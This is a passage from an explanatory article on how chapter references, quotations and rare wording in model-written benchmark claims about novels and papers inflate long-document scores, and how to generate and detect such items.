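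Fact-checking provides a more direct test on a newer model. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 4.8 judging the same claims with an identical prompt but different evidence. On 63 claims from a general fact-checking collection, the model scored 81.0% with no evidence, 38.1% with evidence from a simple word-matching search, and 87.3% with the correct evidence. On 55 claims about climate, the corresponding scores were 69.1%, 60.0% and 70.9%.

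The paper attributes the 49-point difference between the searched and the correct evidence to retrieval. That is fair as a comparison of two kinds of evidence, but it shows little about how much evidence helps compared with having none. Claude got 81.0% right from the claim alone, so most of the difference comes from poor search results lowering its accuracy. The correct evidence added only 6.3 points to the claim alone, or four claims out of 63, and only one correct answer on the climate claims.

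These claims are about the real world, and Claude presumably knew much of what it needed from training. The same could be true of a claim about a famous novel. If a model remembers from training that the White Rabbit acts as a herald, it can judge that part of the *Alice* claim without the book, and the chapter number makes little difference. A model remembers less about an obscure or newly published novel, so a clue could help more there.

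### From an accuracy gain to a benchmark score

Location clues affect only some of the items in a benchmark. Suppose a share *p* of the items contain clues, and the clues raise accuracy on those items by Δ points. If accuracy would otherwise be *A* on all items, the observed score is:

(1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × (*A* + Δ) = *A* + *p* × Δ

The rise in the score is therefore the share of items with clues multiplied by the accuracy gain on them. With the 15.4% share from the CLIPPER audit, a gain of 18.2 points raises the score by 0.154 × 18.2, or 2.8 points, and a gain of 44.5 points raises it by 6.9 points.

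These numbers are illustrations, not estimates of how much any real benchmark is inflated. The 15.4% comes from an early generation method, not from the 19,000 claims that Pham and colleagues released. The accuracy gains come from unrelated experiments, each with its own flaw:

| Comparison that supplies the gain | Gain in points | Rise in score if 15.4% of items have clues | Why the gain may be wrong for a location clue |
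|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, correct evidence instead of none (63 claims) | 6.3 | 1.0 | The model had no long text to search, and knew many answers already |
| NoCha, a sentence or two instead of the whole book | 18.2 | 2.8 | The pairs differ in difficulty, and no model learned any locations |
| NoCha, story instead of collection, Claude 3 Opus over 69 pairs | 26.1 | 4.0 | The model no longer has to read the rest of the collection |
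| *NoLiMa*, four names added to one-step questions at 32,000 tokens | 36.9 | 5.7 | The names include the answer, and the original questions are unusually hard to search for |
| NoCha, story instead of collection, largest drop for Claude 3 Opus | 44.5 | 6.9 | It is the worst case for the model that suffered most, and the text is much shorter |

The share is uncertain too. With only 8 of 52 claims affected, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 28%, even if we treat the claims as independent. Over that range, a gain of 18.2 points on the affected claims would raise the overall score by about 1.5 to 5 points, and a gain of 44.5 points would raise it by about 3.6 to 12. The interval covers only chance in the selection of claims, not differences between generators or prompts.

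Whatever the true gain is, clues can raise a score by at most *p* × (100 − *A*) points, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. A 15.4% share could add no more than 7.7 points for a model that would score 50% without clues, and no more than 1.5 points for one that would score 90%. Clues can therefore distort the strongest models' scores by the fewest points, although 1.5 points may still matter when several models are close together at the top.

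The formula also assumes that the items with clues would have been as hard as the others without their clues, which might not be true. For example, generators may add chapter numbers mostly to claims about minor events that would otherwise be hard to identify. The average score on the affected items could then look normal even though the clues had made them much easier. Measuring the accuracy gain therefore requires testing the same items with and without their clues, rather than comparing them with different items that lack clues.

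### How clues can change a ranking

A clue to where the evidence is helps a model that is bad at searching more than one that is bad at reasoning, so it can change how the models rank. A rise of a few points would do little harm if every model gained equally.

Suppose a model finds the evidence for a claim pair with probability *s* and, once it has the evidence, judges the pair correctly with probability *r*. If it doesn't find the evidence, it answers "false" to both claims and gets no credit. Its pair accuracy is then *s* × *r*. A perfect location clue raises *s* to 1 and pair accuracy to *r*, a gain of (1 − *s*) × *r*.

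In a made-up example, Model A is weak at searching and finds the evidence 60% of the time, but it judges 90% of pairs correctly once it has the evidence. Model B is weak at reasoning. It finds the evidence 95% of the time but then judges only 60% of pairs correctly.

| | Model A (weak at searching) | Model B (weak at reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs without clues | 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% | 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% |
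| Accuracy on pairs with clues | 90% | 60% |
| Gain from a clue | 36 points | 3 points |
| Score when 15.4% of pairs have clues | 54 + 0.154 × 36 = 59.5% | 57 + 0.154 × 3 = 57.5% |

Without clues, Model B leads by 3 points. When 15.4% of the pairs have clues, Model A leads by 2, so someone using those scores to choose a model for searching through long documents would pick the worse one.

The order changes once the share of affected pairs exceeds the original lead divided by the difference between the two gains. Here that threshold is 3 ÷ (36 − 3), or about 9%. At a share of 15.4%, these gains can overturn a lead of up to 5.1 points.

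The 25 story pairs from NoCha show how clues could affect the ranking of real models. Assume that 15.4% of the pairs contained clues and that a clue helped each model as much as having only the relevant story, which is generous. GPT-4o would then rise from 48% to 51.7% and move ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash, with which it was tied. Claude 3 Opus would gain the most, 6.2 points, but would still be last at 38.2%. No other positions would change. GPT-4o would overtake Claude 3.5 Sonnet only if more than a quarter of the pairs contained clues.

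## Generating items without location clues

A benchmark's designer can avoid much of this distortion when generating items, before any filtering. The most important choice is what text to give the generator, since it cannot quote a novel's sentences if it never receives them. The designer can also change the form the generator fills in and how precisely each item names people and events.

### From book to outline to claim

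Pham and colleagues wrote their 19,000 released claims from condensed versions of the books. The name CLIPPER comes from this method, "Compressing Long Inputs", which has five steps:

1. GPT-4o summarizes the whole book in a few paragraphs, averaging 618 tokens.
2. Claude reads the book one chapter at a time and writes an outline of each chapter. An outline has a one-sentence synopsis, five to seven major events in order, and a list of characters. Each event is a single sentence that must specify what happens, where, and who is involved.
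3. Claude picks two or three related events and writes a claim pair about them. For a book-level claim, it works from the chapter outlines. For a chapter-level claim, it receives the book summary and one chapter's outline.
4. A model removes claims that repeat the content of other claims. This eliminates 59.4% of the original claims.
5. A model splits each claim into parts and checks the parts, and the connection between them, against the outline. This eliminates another 2.4%.

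Only about 38% of the claims survive, so Claude must have written roughly 50,000 to produce 19,000. The paper is inconsistent about which model did the last two steps. According to the main text, Claude removed the duplicates and GPT-4o checked the claims, but the appendix on costs reverses these roles.

A book's chapter outlines total 8,745 tokens on average, about a tenth of the book's length, or some 380 tokens per chapter. The team had Claude write them because GPT-4o tended to interpret events instead of just reporting them.

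Outlines also make the fifth step practical. Models were failing to check claims against an entire novel, whereas checking a claim against an outline takes only a short read. The team reviewed 72 claim pairs by hand and disagreed with the model's verdict on one. However, this step cannot catch mistakes in the outline, because the model compares the claim with the outline, not the book.

### The audit of 66 claims

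The team checked 66 of the finished claims by hand, using the same six novels as in its audit of claims written from whole books. It found no explicit references. Fifty-five claims (83.3%) had no errors, six were invalid, three had rationales that cited the wrong chapters, and two were duplicates.

The drop from eight explicit references in 52 claims to none in 66 is unlikely to be due to chance. If both methods produced such references equally often and the claims were independent, all eight would fall in the whole-book sample only about once in a thousand times. But 66 claims are too few to show that the problem is gone. At the 95% confidence level, the result is still compatible with a true rate as high as 4.4%, or about 840 of the released claims.

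Outlines helped much less with validity. The share of invalid claims fell only from 11.5% to 9.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors in the outlines may explain some of the remaining invalid claims.

The outline method was also cheaper, at about 5 cents per claim compared with an estimated 7 cents using whole books. Writing the summaries and outlines costs about 1.3 cents per claim, but the generator then reads a short outline instead of a whole book. Claims without errors cost about 6 cents each with outlines and 26 cents with whole books, not including the cost of checking for errors.

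### Why outlines produced fewer clues

Since the bans and the form stayed the same, the change of input is the most likely cause of the improvement. This change makes quotations unlikely, because the novelist's wording can appear in a claim only if Claude copies it into the outline and then from the outline into the claim.

The absence of chapter numbers is harder to explain, because the outlines still included them. The shorter input may have helped Claude follow the ban, or the outlines may have given it better ways to identify an event. Each event in the outlines comes with a place and a list of participants, so Claude could identify the Rabbit's appearance as a herald by mentioning the trial over the stolen tarts, and would have less need for "in Chapter 11". There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

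Auditing another set of claims from the same study could help separate the effect of length from the effect of the author's prose. For a training experiment, Pham and colleagues also generated 19,000 claims about short stories averaging 742 tokens. Because the stories were so short, they skipped the outlines and gave Claude the original text. If these claims contain many quotations, access to the prose is probably the main cause, but if they contain almost none, length probably matters more. The team did not report such an audit, and it would not resolve the question of chapter numbers, since stories that short rarely have chapters.

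The audit's category covers only chapter references and direct quotations, so less obvious clues could remain. In one released claim, a man named Costigan rescues Clio from a Nevian city "using a stolen space-speedster". If the novel uses that odd compound, or mentions Nevian cities in only a few places, a text search would quickly narrow down the location. Names and memorable nouns like these tend to survive when a book is condensed, even though most of its sentences are removed.

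### What outlines leave out

An outline with five to seven events per chapter records about one event for every 560 to 790 tokens of an average book. It omits most smaller details, such as what a character was holding or a remark that matters only 200 pages later, so the generator cannot write claims about them.

Pham and colleagues suggest that this is why their claims are easier than those in NoCha, the benchmark written by human readers. After training on other CLIPPER claims, Llama 3.1 8B's pair accuracy rose from 27.9% to 76.0% on the CLIPPER test claims and from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha. Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 51.0% to 73.9% on the CLIPPER claims and from 24.1% to 32.4% on NoCha.

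Training on similar claims explains part of the later gap but not the gap before training. The books also differ. NoCha uses recent fiction of up to 336,000 tokens, while the CLIPPER collection consists of old books of at most 128,000. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from missing details.

This matters for location clues because major events are easier to find. A novel usually builds up to a murder, describes it at length and refers back to it, so a model has many chances to find it, but it may have only one chance to find a minor remark. Outlines therefore keep chapter numbers and quotations out of the claims, but they also select claims that need less searching. A hard search test would need outlines with more minor events, which Pham and colleagues propose for future work. Longer outlines would cost more and might bring back some of the problems of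 long input.

### Reasoning skeletons of scientific papers

*SPARK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to scientific papers, to produce questions for training models rather than testing them. The questions had to make sense to a reader without the paper. The generator reads a condensed version of the paper, called a "reasoning skeleton", which follows the paper's argument instead of its order of sections.

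A model builds the skeleton in two stages. It identifies the main conclusion from the title and abstract, then reads the full paper to find the steps that lead to it. Each step has a description and a list of concrete observations, such as measurements, formulas or the conditions under which a result holds. The prompts for both stages forbid any mention of "the paper", "the authors", sections, figures or tables. The team also discards skeletons that explicitly depend on a figure or table.

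This applies the ban one stage earlier than CLIPPER does. The CLIPPER outlines contain many chapter numbers that the generator has to leave out of its claims, whereas a good skeleton has no section or figure numbers to copy. The question prompt then repeats the ban on references to the source, and a different model answers each question without seeing the paper or the skeleton.

Before the final quality check, 98.55% of the questions were self-contained, compared with 92.39% for the best of the existing datasets that Li and colleagues examined. The final check raised the share to 99.73%. Human experts judged 294 of 300 sampled questions self-contained. The 98.55% figure is not due to the skeletons alone, because a filter for telltale phrases had already removed some bad questions.

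The team also compared skeletons with other kinds of input. It generated 40,000 training questions with each, trained the same 8-billion-parameter model, and measured its average score on four science benchmarks:

| What the generator read | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| Reasoning skeleton | 63.46 |
| Separate passages of the paper | 57.83 |
| Summary of the paper | 56.75 |
| Whole paper | 54.31 |

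Generating questions from the whole paper gave the worst results, which fits the experience with whole novels. But an ordinary summary did slightly worse than unsummarized passages, so condensing a text is not enough, and it matters a great deal what the summary keeps. The scores measure how useful the questions were for training. Li and colleagues did not compare how many references to the source each kind of input produced.

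A self-contained question can also make searching easier. The *SPARK* questions average 378 tokens, the longest of the six datasets in the comparison, because they must supply all the necessary background. That length is harmless when nobody has to search the paper, but in a test on long documents it would give the model many words to look for.

### Questions by people who had not seen the text

Researchers faced the same problem when people wrote the questions. People who can see a passage tend to ask about it and reuse its words, so several benchmark makers withheld the text from their question writers.

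In *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) describe the closest precedent for the CLIPPER method, a collection of 46,765 questions about books and film scripts. They paid people to write questions from Wikipedia plot summaries without showing them the full stories. The writers had to imagine testing students who had read the story but not the summary. The instructions encouraged them to use their own words, and the website blocked copying.

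The summaries averaged about 660 tokens, close to the length of the CLIPPER book summaries, while the stories averaged around 62,000. Kočiský and colleagues expected that writers who saw only a summary would be much less likely to ask about a single passage. Consistent with this, they found that 44.05% of the answers appeared word for word in the summary and 29.57% in the story. This is weak evidence at best, because it concerns the answers rather than the questions, and many of the matches could be short answers such as names.

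Later researchers found these questions less demanding than their writers had hoped. *TVShowGuess* (2022), a benchmark about characters in television series, criticizes questions written from summaries because the story usually states the evidence explicitly, so they need little reasoning. It also notes that summaries of single scenes lead mostly to questions with evidence in one place, while questions from summaries of whole books sometimes require a reader to connect a broad description with the smaller events that make it up. For example, "They fall out over money" might correspond to five short scenes, none of which mentions a falling-out. A designer can therefore influence an item's evidence scope by choosing how much of the story the summary covers.

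Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) withheld much more from the question writers for *TyDi QA*, a benchmark of 204,000 questions with answers in 11 languages. The writers saw only the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and had to ask something they wanted to know that those characters did not answer. The opening was only meant to give them ideas, so a writer who saw "Apple is a fruit" could ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. The team then used a Google search to find a Wikipedia article for each question, and other people looked for the answer in it.

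Question writers who have not seen the answer have no reason to use its words or grammar. Clark and colleagues point out that by 2020 models had mostly solved the benchmarks whose writers saw the answers, but benchmarks whose writers did not see them were still largely unsolved. They also cite earlier research in which simple word matching worked well on the first group but not the second. The benchmarks differed in other ways too, so this is only suggestive evidence for withholding the answer.

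With this method, between 46% and 82% of questions had no answer in the article that the search found, so a designer would need about 1,850 to 5,600 questions to get 1,000 with answers. The unanswerable questions can still test whether a model reports that the answer is missing. Some questions were also vague. For example, "What is sugar made from?" could be about sugar's chemical formula or the plant it comes from.

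A third example comes from searches for pages in document collections. The first version of the ViDoRe benchmark left little room for improvement, with models scoring above 90% on nDCG@5, a measure of how high the relevant pages rank among the first five results. A model had written the queries for half of the benchmark's datasets. *ViDoRe Benchmark V2* (Macé, Loison and Faysse, 2025) introduced "blind contextual querying", combining model-written queries with human work. According to *NanoVDR* (2026), the query writers received information about a document but not its full pages, to make them less inclined to extract queries from the text.

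The best scores on the second version were between 59% and 65%. Some of the drop may come from the blind queries, but Macé and colleagues also added longer queries and queries that need several documents, so their results don't isolate the effect.

Blind writing suits questions better than true-or-false claims. A writer can ask who stole the tarts without knowing the answer, but needs to know it to label a claim reliably. A designer could still have one model write questions from a table of contents or a short summary, have another find the answers in the book, and then turn the answers into claim pairs. *DR Pixel* used a similar order for scientific papers.

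### Reasons to show the generator everything

Some recent methods still give the generator the full text. They produce training data, where location clues may matter less, but they show what a designer loses by using outlines instead.

In *LongForge* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a whole document and writes five questions about it at once. The prompt requires each question to combine evidence from several places, need several steps of reasoning, and rely on different evidence from the others as far as possible. The last requirement worked very well, as the five questions for the median document shared almost no evidence. A model working from an outline can spread its questions only over the events the outline lists. However, the LongForge prompt does not ban quotations or mentions of location, and the later checks cover only whether the answers are correct and complete.

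*LongCrafter* (Yuan, Xu et al., 2026) goes further and puts locations directly into the generator's input. One model copies relevant snippets word for word, records their positions, and links them in a graph of their dependencies. The generator then writes a question from the graph and the original text. This lets the team control difficulty by requiring a question to use every important snippet. Without the graph, GPT-5's average difficulty rating for tasks with widely scattered evidence fell from 2.59 to 1.74.

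The generator in this method is given text snippets and their positions, which it can turn into location clues. Yuan and colleagues did not report how often quotations or positions appeared in the questions. A safer version for benchmarks might replace each snippet with a paraphrase and keep the positions in a separate file. The graph would still show which facts are related, but the generator would have no original wording to quote.

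### Changing the form and the prompt

The CLIPPER form puts claims and rationales in one response, so chapter numbers from one rationale may carry over into the next claim. Moving the location fields to the end of the form does not prevent this if the model writes several claims in a row.

Separate calls would solve the problem of location clues. The generator would write only claims in the first call, and a model would add the rationale and chapter numbers to each finished claim in the second. Chen, Jia and colleagues divide the work in roughly this way, with one call that returns only questions and a new call for each answer. They did not test whether this reduces location clues. Neither did Pham and colleagues, whose outline method produced no explicit references even with everything in one response. The case for separate calls is therefore strongest when the generator has to read the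 full text.

Writing claims and rationales together accounts for about three of the five cents that a CLIPPER claim costs. A second call to write the rationale at the same price would raise the total to about eight cents, more than the whole-book method, although a call that reads only a few outlines should cost less. The second call would also help check the claim, which may be ambiguous or wrong if the second model cannot find the events or finds them in different chapters from those the generator used.

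A designer who wants the generator to report its sources can give each event in the outline an arbitrary label, such as K7Q, instead of a chapter number. The generator lists the labels of the events it used, and a program looks up the chapters. *LongForge* does something similar when it analyzes answers, with the model giving only sentence numbers and a program retrieving the sentences. The generator might still copy a label into a claim, as happened with the hidden tree labels in *XL-DocBench*. But the label wouldn't help the tested model find the evidence, and the designer could detect the copied label with a simple search.

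Names need a different approach, since a claim has to identify its characters and events somehow. *SPARK* prompts its generator to replace sample codes, instrument names and obscure place names with general descriptions. The *Alice* claim might then become "The animal that Alice follows underground later acts as a herald at a royal court." The tested model can no longer search for "White Rabbit" and has to work out which animal this is. *NoLiMa* found large gains from matching words, which suggests that such changes could make the search considerably harder.

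General descriptions can also make a claim ambiguous. "A young woman turns down a man she does not love" would be a poor claim about *Anne of the Island*, because Anne refuses several men. A description has to avoid the book's most distinctive words but still fit only one event. In a claim pair, the detail that changes must also be precise. If the false version replaces "herald" with "servant", a reader could reasonably call both versions true.

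The generator should also be allowed to write no questions. Li and colleagues tell theirs to return an empty list if a question would depend on details specific to the paper or would be too trivial. They allow up to four questions per paper, yet 325,000 skeletons yielded only 293,000 questions after the early filters. The CLIPPER prompt also lets Claude report that it found no meaningful claim, but it also includes a request for "as many valid facts as possible". That request may lead a generator to use minor events that it can identify only by giving their chapter. Limiting the generator to a few claims per chapter would make this somewhat less likely, but producing the same number of items would require processing more books.

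## Detecting chapter references and quotations in the wording

Careful generation can still leave some clues and cannot fix existing items, so a designer needs a way to search a finished set. A program can find many chapter references by matching text patterns, and much copied wording by comparing each item with its source text. A language model can then look for clues that have no fixed form, such as "shortly after the trial begins".

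*Reading Between the Chapters* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) describes CrossChapterQA, a benchmark of 1,853 questions about 14 out-of-copyright books. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the questions, each of which needs evidence from at least two separate parts of a book. An automatic check confirms that no question names a chapter, stave or story. The pattern list for such a check has to fit the book, because *A Christmas Carol* has five staves instead of chapters and the Sherlock Holmes collections consist of stories.

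### Listing the book's own divisions

The first step is to list the divisions of each source text, with their numbers and titles. The titles are possible clues, and the highest number helps rule out false alarms later.

A designer with hundreds of books will want to automate this. Pethe, Kim and Skiena (2020) did so in *Chapter Captor* for novels from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They trained a model to mark likely headings, then compared those lines with 1,015 rules. The rules combine keywords such as "Chapter" and "Volume", punctuation, titles, Roman numerals in either case, and numbers in digits or words.

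Precision is the share of a program's flags that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags. On 640 test books, the model alone had a precision of 2% and a recall of 67%. Adding the rules and a search for missing chapters raised these to 75% and 79%. For example, if the program had found Chapters 10 and 12, it looked for a Chapter 11 in the same format. A final cleanup brought both to 78%. Some of the remaining errors were in the answer key, which had wrong heading labels for several books.

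Headings are easier to find than references inside a sentence, because a heading usually has a line to itself. But the variety of heading forms matters for references too, because a generator given "CHAPTER the Eleventh" may write the number in any of these forms.

### Building the patterns in stages

A text pattern, or regular expression, describes a family of phrases in a form that a program can search for. The pattern `chapters?\s+\d+`, for instance, matches "chapter" or "chapters", a space, and any number in digits. The search should ignore the difference between capitals and small letters. A designer can start there and add one family at a time:

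| Stage | What the pattern matches | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Digits | "Chapter" and a number in digits, including ranges and lists | "Chapter 11", "Chapters 3, 5 and 9" |
| 2. Roman numerals | "Chapter" and a Roman numeral | "Chapter XI", "chapter xi" |
| 3. Number words | A number word before or after "chapter" | "Chapter Eleven", "the eleventh chapter" |
| 4. Abbreviations | A short form and a number | "Ch. 11", "chap. XI" |
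| 5. Other divisions | Another kind of division and a number | "Part 8", "Stave III", "page 212" |
| 6. Positions | A word for a position, with a word for a part of the book | "the closing chapter", "the novel's final pages" |
| 7. Titles | Any title from the book's own list, with or without "The" | "Who Stole the Tarts?" |

*ReGround*, the benchmark of reviewers' comments on scientific papers, used a similar approach. Its makers read 250 randomly chosen author replies and kept adding patterns for the references they found, such as "§5", "Figs. 4–6" and "L120–L130". They also matched section names such as "Results section", much as stage 7 matches chapter titles. They removed about 18% of the comment-evidence pairs because the comment already named its evidence.

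They also found that ordinary sentence splitters fail on abbreviations. A program that splits text at every period will put "Ch." at the end of one piece and "11" at the start of the next, so the stage 4 pattern will match neither. Searching the whole item before splitting it is safer.

### A test on eleven sentences

Before running the patterns on a real set, a designer should try them on sentences with known answers, including some that ought not to match. These eleven are made up for the purpose:

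| Test sentence | Stage that matches | Location clue? |
|---|---|---|
| The Rabbit acts as a herald in Chapter 11. | 1 | Yes |
| Dorian murders Basil in chapter XIII. | 2 | Yes |
| In the second chapter, Tom's friends whitewash a fence. | 3 | Yes |
| The creature first opens its eyes in ch. 5. | 4 | Yes |
| Levin finds faith in Part 8. | 5 | Yes |
| Dorian stabs his portrait in the closing chapter. | 6 | Yes |
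| The Hatter testifies in "Who Stole the Tarts?" | 7 | Yes |
| College opens a new chapter in her life. | None | No |
| What part did the Rabbit play in the trial? | 5 | No |
| The clerk refuses to book two rooms. | 5 | No |
| Alice swims in a pool of tears. | 7 | Doubtful |

The patterns find all seven clues, but they also match three of the other four sentences. They don't match "a new chapter in her life" only because "new" is not on the list of positions. A pattern for the word "chapter" alone would flag it, along with any claim about the "grim chapter of the Mosaic Law" that Aunt Polly delivers in *Tom Sawyer*. Even the narrower patterns would wrongly flag "the closing chapter of her girlhood" at stage 6.

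A pattern that accepts any string of Roman numeral letters would match "What part did" as a reference to a numbered part, because D and I are both Roman numerals. Accepting only correctly formed numerals no higher than the number of divisions in the book prevents this. The upper limit also excludes "mix", a correctly formed numeral for 1,009.

The clerk's sentence matches because "book two" could refer to a division of the text. A designer can avoid this kind of false match by searching for "book", "part" or "letter" only when the source text has such divisions. *Anna Karenina*, for example, has a Part 8, but *Alice* has none of these divisions.

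"The Pool of Tears" is harder to judge because it is both the title of Chapter 2 and the plainest description of what Alice swims in. Many chapter titles name an event or a place, so a match at stage 7 is better treated as a reason to look at the item than to discard it. A person also has to look at claims in which the chapter number is the subject, and these need different treatment.

A perfect result on these sentences would prove little, since the same person wrote the patterns and the examples. *PRAIB* (2026), a study of model-written peer reviews, uses a similar pattern to count references to figures, theorems, pages and other parts of a paper. It warns that reviewers don't write these references in a standard form, and claims to capture only the majority of them. *ReGround* revised its patterns once more after inspecting the finished dataset. A benchmark designer should likewise read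 some items that the patterns did not flag and add any new forms to the list.

### SPARK's 21 patterns

SPARK, the method that writes training questions from the reasoning skeletons of scientific papers, includes a published list of this type. Li and colleagues search each question for 21 patterns and discard it if even one matches. The patterns fall into five groups:

- references to the source document, such as "the paper", "the authors" or "this research";
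- references to supplied material, such as "provided text" or "according to the provided";
- references to internal evidence, such as "supporting evidence" or "internal context";
- reporting phrases, such as "the text states" or "the text shows";
- references to elements of the document.

Only the last group is mainly about location. The other four mainly catch questions that are not self-contained.

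The list would also need changes before anyone used it on novels. "The study" would flag many claims about the murder in *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, because the victim dies in his study. A character might read "the paper" at breakfast or walk down "the passage". Li and colleagues could tolerate such false alarms because they had hundreds of thousands of questions and could drop some.

The third group includes "internal scientific facts", an odd phrase for a science question that the generator seems to have picked up from its instructions. A designer can therefore add distinctive terms from their own prompt to the list. For claims written with the CLIPPER method, these might include "outline", "synopsis" and "major event".

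### Why quotation marks are a poor signal

Flagging every item that contains quotation marks is simple, but it would catch many items that don't reveal the evidence. Writers also put quotation marks around nicknames, titles and words they use ironically. Even a real quotation may appear too often to identify one scene. For example, the Queen of Hearts shouts "Off with her head!" in both Chapter 8 and Chapter 12.

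A search for quotation marks would also miss every near-quotation.

Quotations can also cause false matches in a search for chapter references. Authors who reply to a review often quote it, and *ReGround* found that references inside the quoted text triggered its search patterns. It removed about 20% of the sentences because they closely matched the review. An item about a novel could have the same problem if it quotes a character who mentions a chapter of the Bible.

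### Finding shared runs and counting them

Comparing the item with the book works better than looking for punctuation. The method has four steps:

1. Convert the item and the source text to small letters, remove punctuation and formatting marks, and turn hyphens into spaces.
2. Find every run of consecutive words that the two have in common, and note the longest.
3. Count how often each of the longer runs occurs in the source text, and in how many chapters.
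4. Flag the item if a run of at least four words occurs in only one chapter.

When Alice arrives at the trial in chapter 11 of *Alice*, the White Rabbit is standing near the King "with a trumpet in one hand, and a scroll of parchment in the other". A generator might write the claim "The White Rabbit stands near the King with a trumpet in one hand and a parchment scroll in the other."

The claim has no quotation marks and no chapter number, and it reverses "scroll" and "parchment". After the first step, the longest run of words it shares with the book is eight words, "with a trumpet in one hand and a". Without that step, the run would end at "hand", because the book has a comma there and the claim does not.

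The run occurs once in the book, so a text search leads straight to the scene. Other runs of similar length are much less informative:

| Words in an item | Length | Where they occur in *Alice* |
|---|---|---|
| "with a trumpet in one hand and a" | 8 | Once, in Chapter 11 |
| "blew three blasts on the trumpet" | 6 | Twice, both times in Chapter 11 |
| "in one hand and a" | 5 | In Chapter 2 and twice in Chapter 11 |
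| "off with her head" | 4 | In several chapters, including 8 and 12 |

The five-word run is a common way to describe someone with full hands. It appears in Chapter 2, where the Rabbit carries gloves and a fan, and in Chapter 11, where the Hatter carries a teacup and some bread-and-butter. The three blasts on the trumpet also occur twice, but both times in the same chapter, so they still reveal it. The number of chapters a phrase appears in therefore matters more than its number of occurrences.

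The program should check all the longer runs, because the longest one may be a stock phrase while a shorter one elsewhere in the item is unique. It should also check both claims in a pair. If the false version gives the Rabbit a lantern instead of a trumpet, its longest run is five words, compared with eight in the true version. A sharp difference like this suggests that the altered detail is inside copied text and that a model could tell the claims apart with a text search.

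### The word-overlap filter

A near-quotation can escape this test if the generator changes a word every few words. Another measure, called ROUGE-L, tolerates such changes because it counts the longest sequence of words that appear in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. If that sequence has *L* words, the question has *m* words and the evidence has *n*, one common version of the score, known as F1, is:

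ROUGE-L F1 = 2*L* ÷ (*m* + *n*)

It ranges from 0, when the two texts share no words, to 1, when they are identical.

Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, needed questions for a search experiment on 200 Wikipedia articles. Their program chose the evidence first, and then the open-weight model Gemma 4 wrote questions about it. A filter rejected a question if its ROUGE-L score against the evidence was above 0.35 or if the two shared any four consecutive words. The model then paraphrased each question that passed, and the paraphrase had to pass the same filter, since new wording can match the evidence in new places.

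The model wrote 2,306 questions, of which 1,945 remained after about 16% were removed. Kuehlkamp and colleagues then selected 951 to balance four types of question, so most of the later reduction was unrelated to copied words. The final questions typically scored between 0.02 and 0.13 against their evidence.

The trumpet claim shows how the two rules differ. The claim has 20 words and the clause about the Rabbit has 21. Their longest common sequence has 15 words, so the ROUGE-L score is 30 ÷ 41, or 0.73, and the filter would easily reject the claim. But the clause ends a 75-word sentence that also describes the throne, the crowd and the Knave in chains. If the whole sentence counts as the evidence, the longest common sequence has 16 words and the score drops to 32 ÷ 95, or 0.34. The claim would then pass the ROUGE-L rule, although it copies just as much, but the rule about four-word runs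 would still catch it.

This is a general weakness of the score. Even a question made entirely of copied words cannot score above 0.35 once the evidence is about 4.7 times as long as the question, or about 94 words for a 20-word question. One of the four question types in Kuehlkamp and colleagues' study uses a whole section of an article as its evidence, and for most of those questions, detection probably depends almost entirely on the four-word rule.

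The four-word rule has the opposite weakness. It rejects a question for sharing "in one hand and" or "at the end of" with the evidence, however often the phrase occurs elsewhere. This matters little when a model can write more questions. For a finished benchmark, first counting how often each shared phrase occurs elsewhere would save questions that share only stock phrases with the evidence.

The filter also needs a reliable record of the evidence. Kuehlkamp and colleagues' experiment provides one because the program picked the passages itself. CrossChapterQA does too, because each question comes with supporting text, mostly quoted, from every chapter needed to answer it. In the whole-book experiment by Pham and colleagues, the rationales for claims often cite the wrong chapters, so relying on them would be risky. For such claims, the filter should compare each one with the entire book.

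### Rare words and names

Even when shared phrases are removed from a question, one unusual word can be enough to identify the source passage. In Kuehlkamp and colleagues' study, BM25, a standard search formula, ranked the right passage first for 36.3% of the 951 questions left after two rounds of filtering.

The *Alice* claim from the CLIPPER audit has the same problem. Without its chapter numbers, it still describes the Rabbit as a herald. That word occurs in Chapter 11, when the King says "Herald, read the accusation!", and seemingly nowhere else in the book. A reader could therefore still use it to find the page after the obvious clue, "in Chapter 11", is deleted.

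A program can count how many chapters contain each word of an item and list the words that occur in only one or two. It should treat related forms as the same word. One CrossChapterQA question mentions a "blistered heel", while the book describes a blister on the heels, and an early version of Sumit and colleagues' question-answering system failed to match the two phrases.

Later versions of that system deliberately exploit rare wording by picking out literal phrases from a question, such as "little brown book", and searching for passages that contain them. On questions about 13 books that Sumit and colleagues had not used during development, the final version found 79% of the required chapters on average, compared with 36% for the first. They also changed many other things between the two versions, so the phrases explain only part of the improvement. The result still shows that banning chapter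 names from questions leaves plenty of other wording that a search system can use.

Unlike a chapter number, a rare word is often necessary, and a rule against every unusual word would reject most good claims. Some benchmarks use descriptions instead of names. CrossChapterQA uses "the worn-out mare", and about a quarter of the Wikipedia questions use vague descriptions such as "the commander". For a finished set, a list of rare words is most useful for ranking items so that people review the most easily searchable ones first.

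### Asking a model about the remaining items

Some clues share neither a pattern nor a phrase with the book. "Soon after the story's only murder" and "in the scene that gives the novel its title" both point to a place, but no one could list all such expressions in advance. A language model can judge them, provided that the questions put to it are narrow:

1. Does the item state or imply where in the book its evidence is? Count chapters, titles, pages and phrases such as "near the end", but not the order of events within the story.
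2. Which exact words do so?
3. Is the location part of what the item asks about, or could the item do without it?
4. Here is the passage in the book that most resembles the item. Does the item repeat its wording closely enough to lead a reader to it?

The second question makes the answers easier to check, because a program can confirm that the quoted words are in the item. For the fourth question, the overlap program can supply the passage, so the model doesn't have to read the whole book. Answers to a general question such as "Is this a good test item?" would not distinguish clues from other faults.

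The judge should preferably be a different model from the generator. Pham and colleagues used a different model to check whether their claims were valid because they were concerned that a model might favor its own work.

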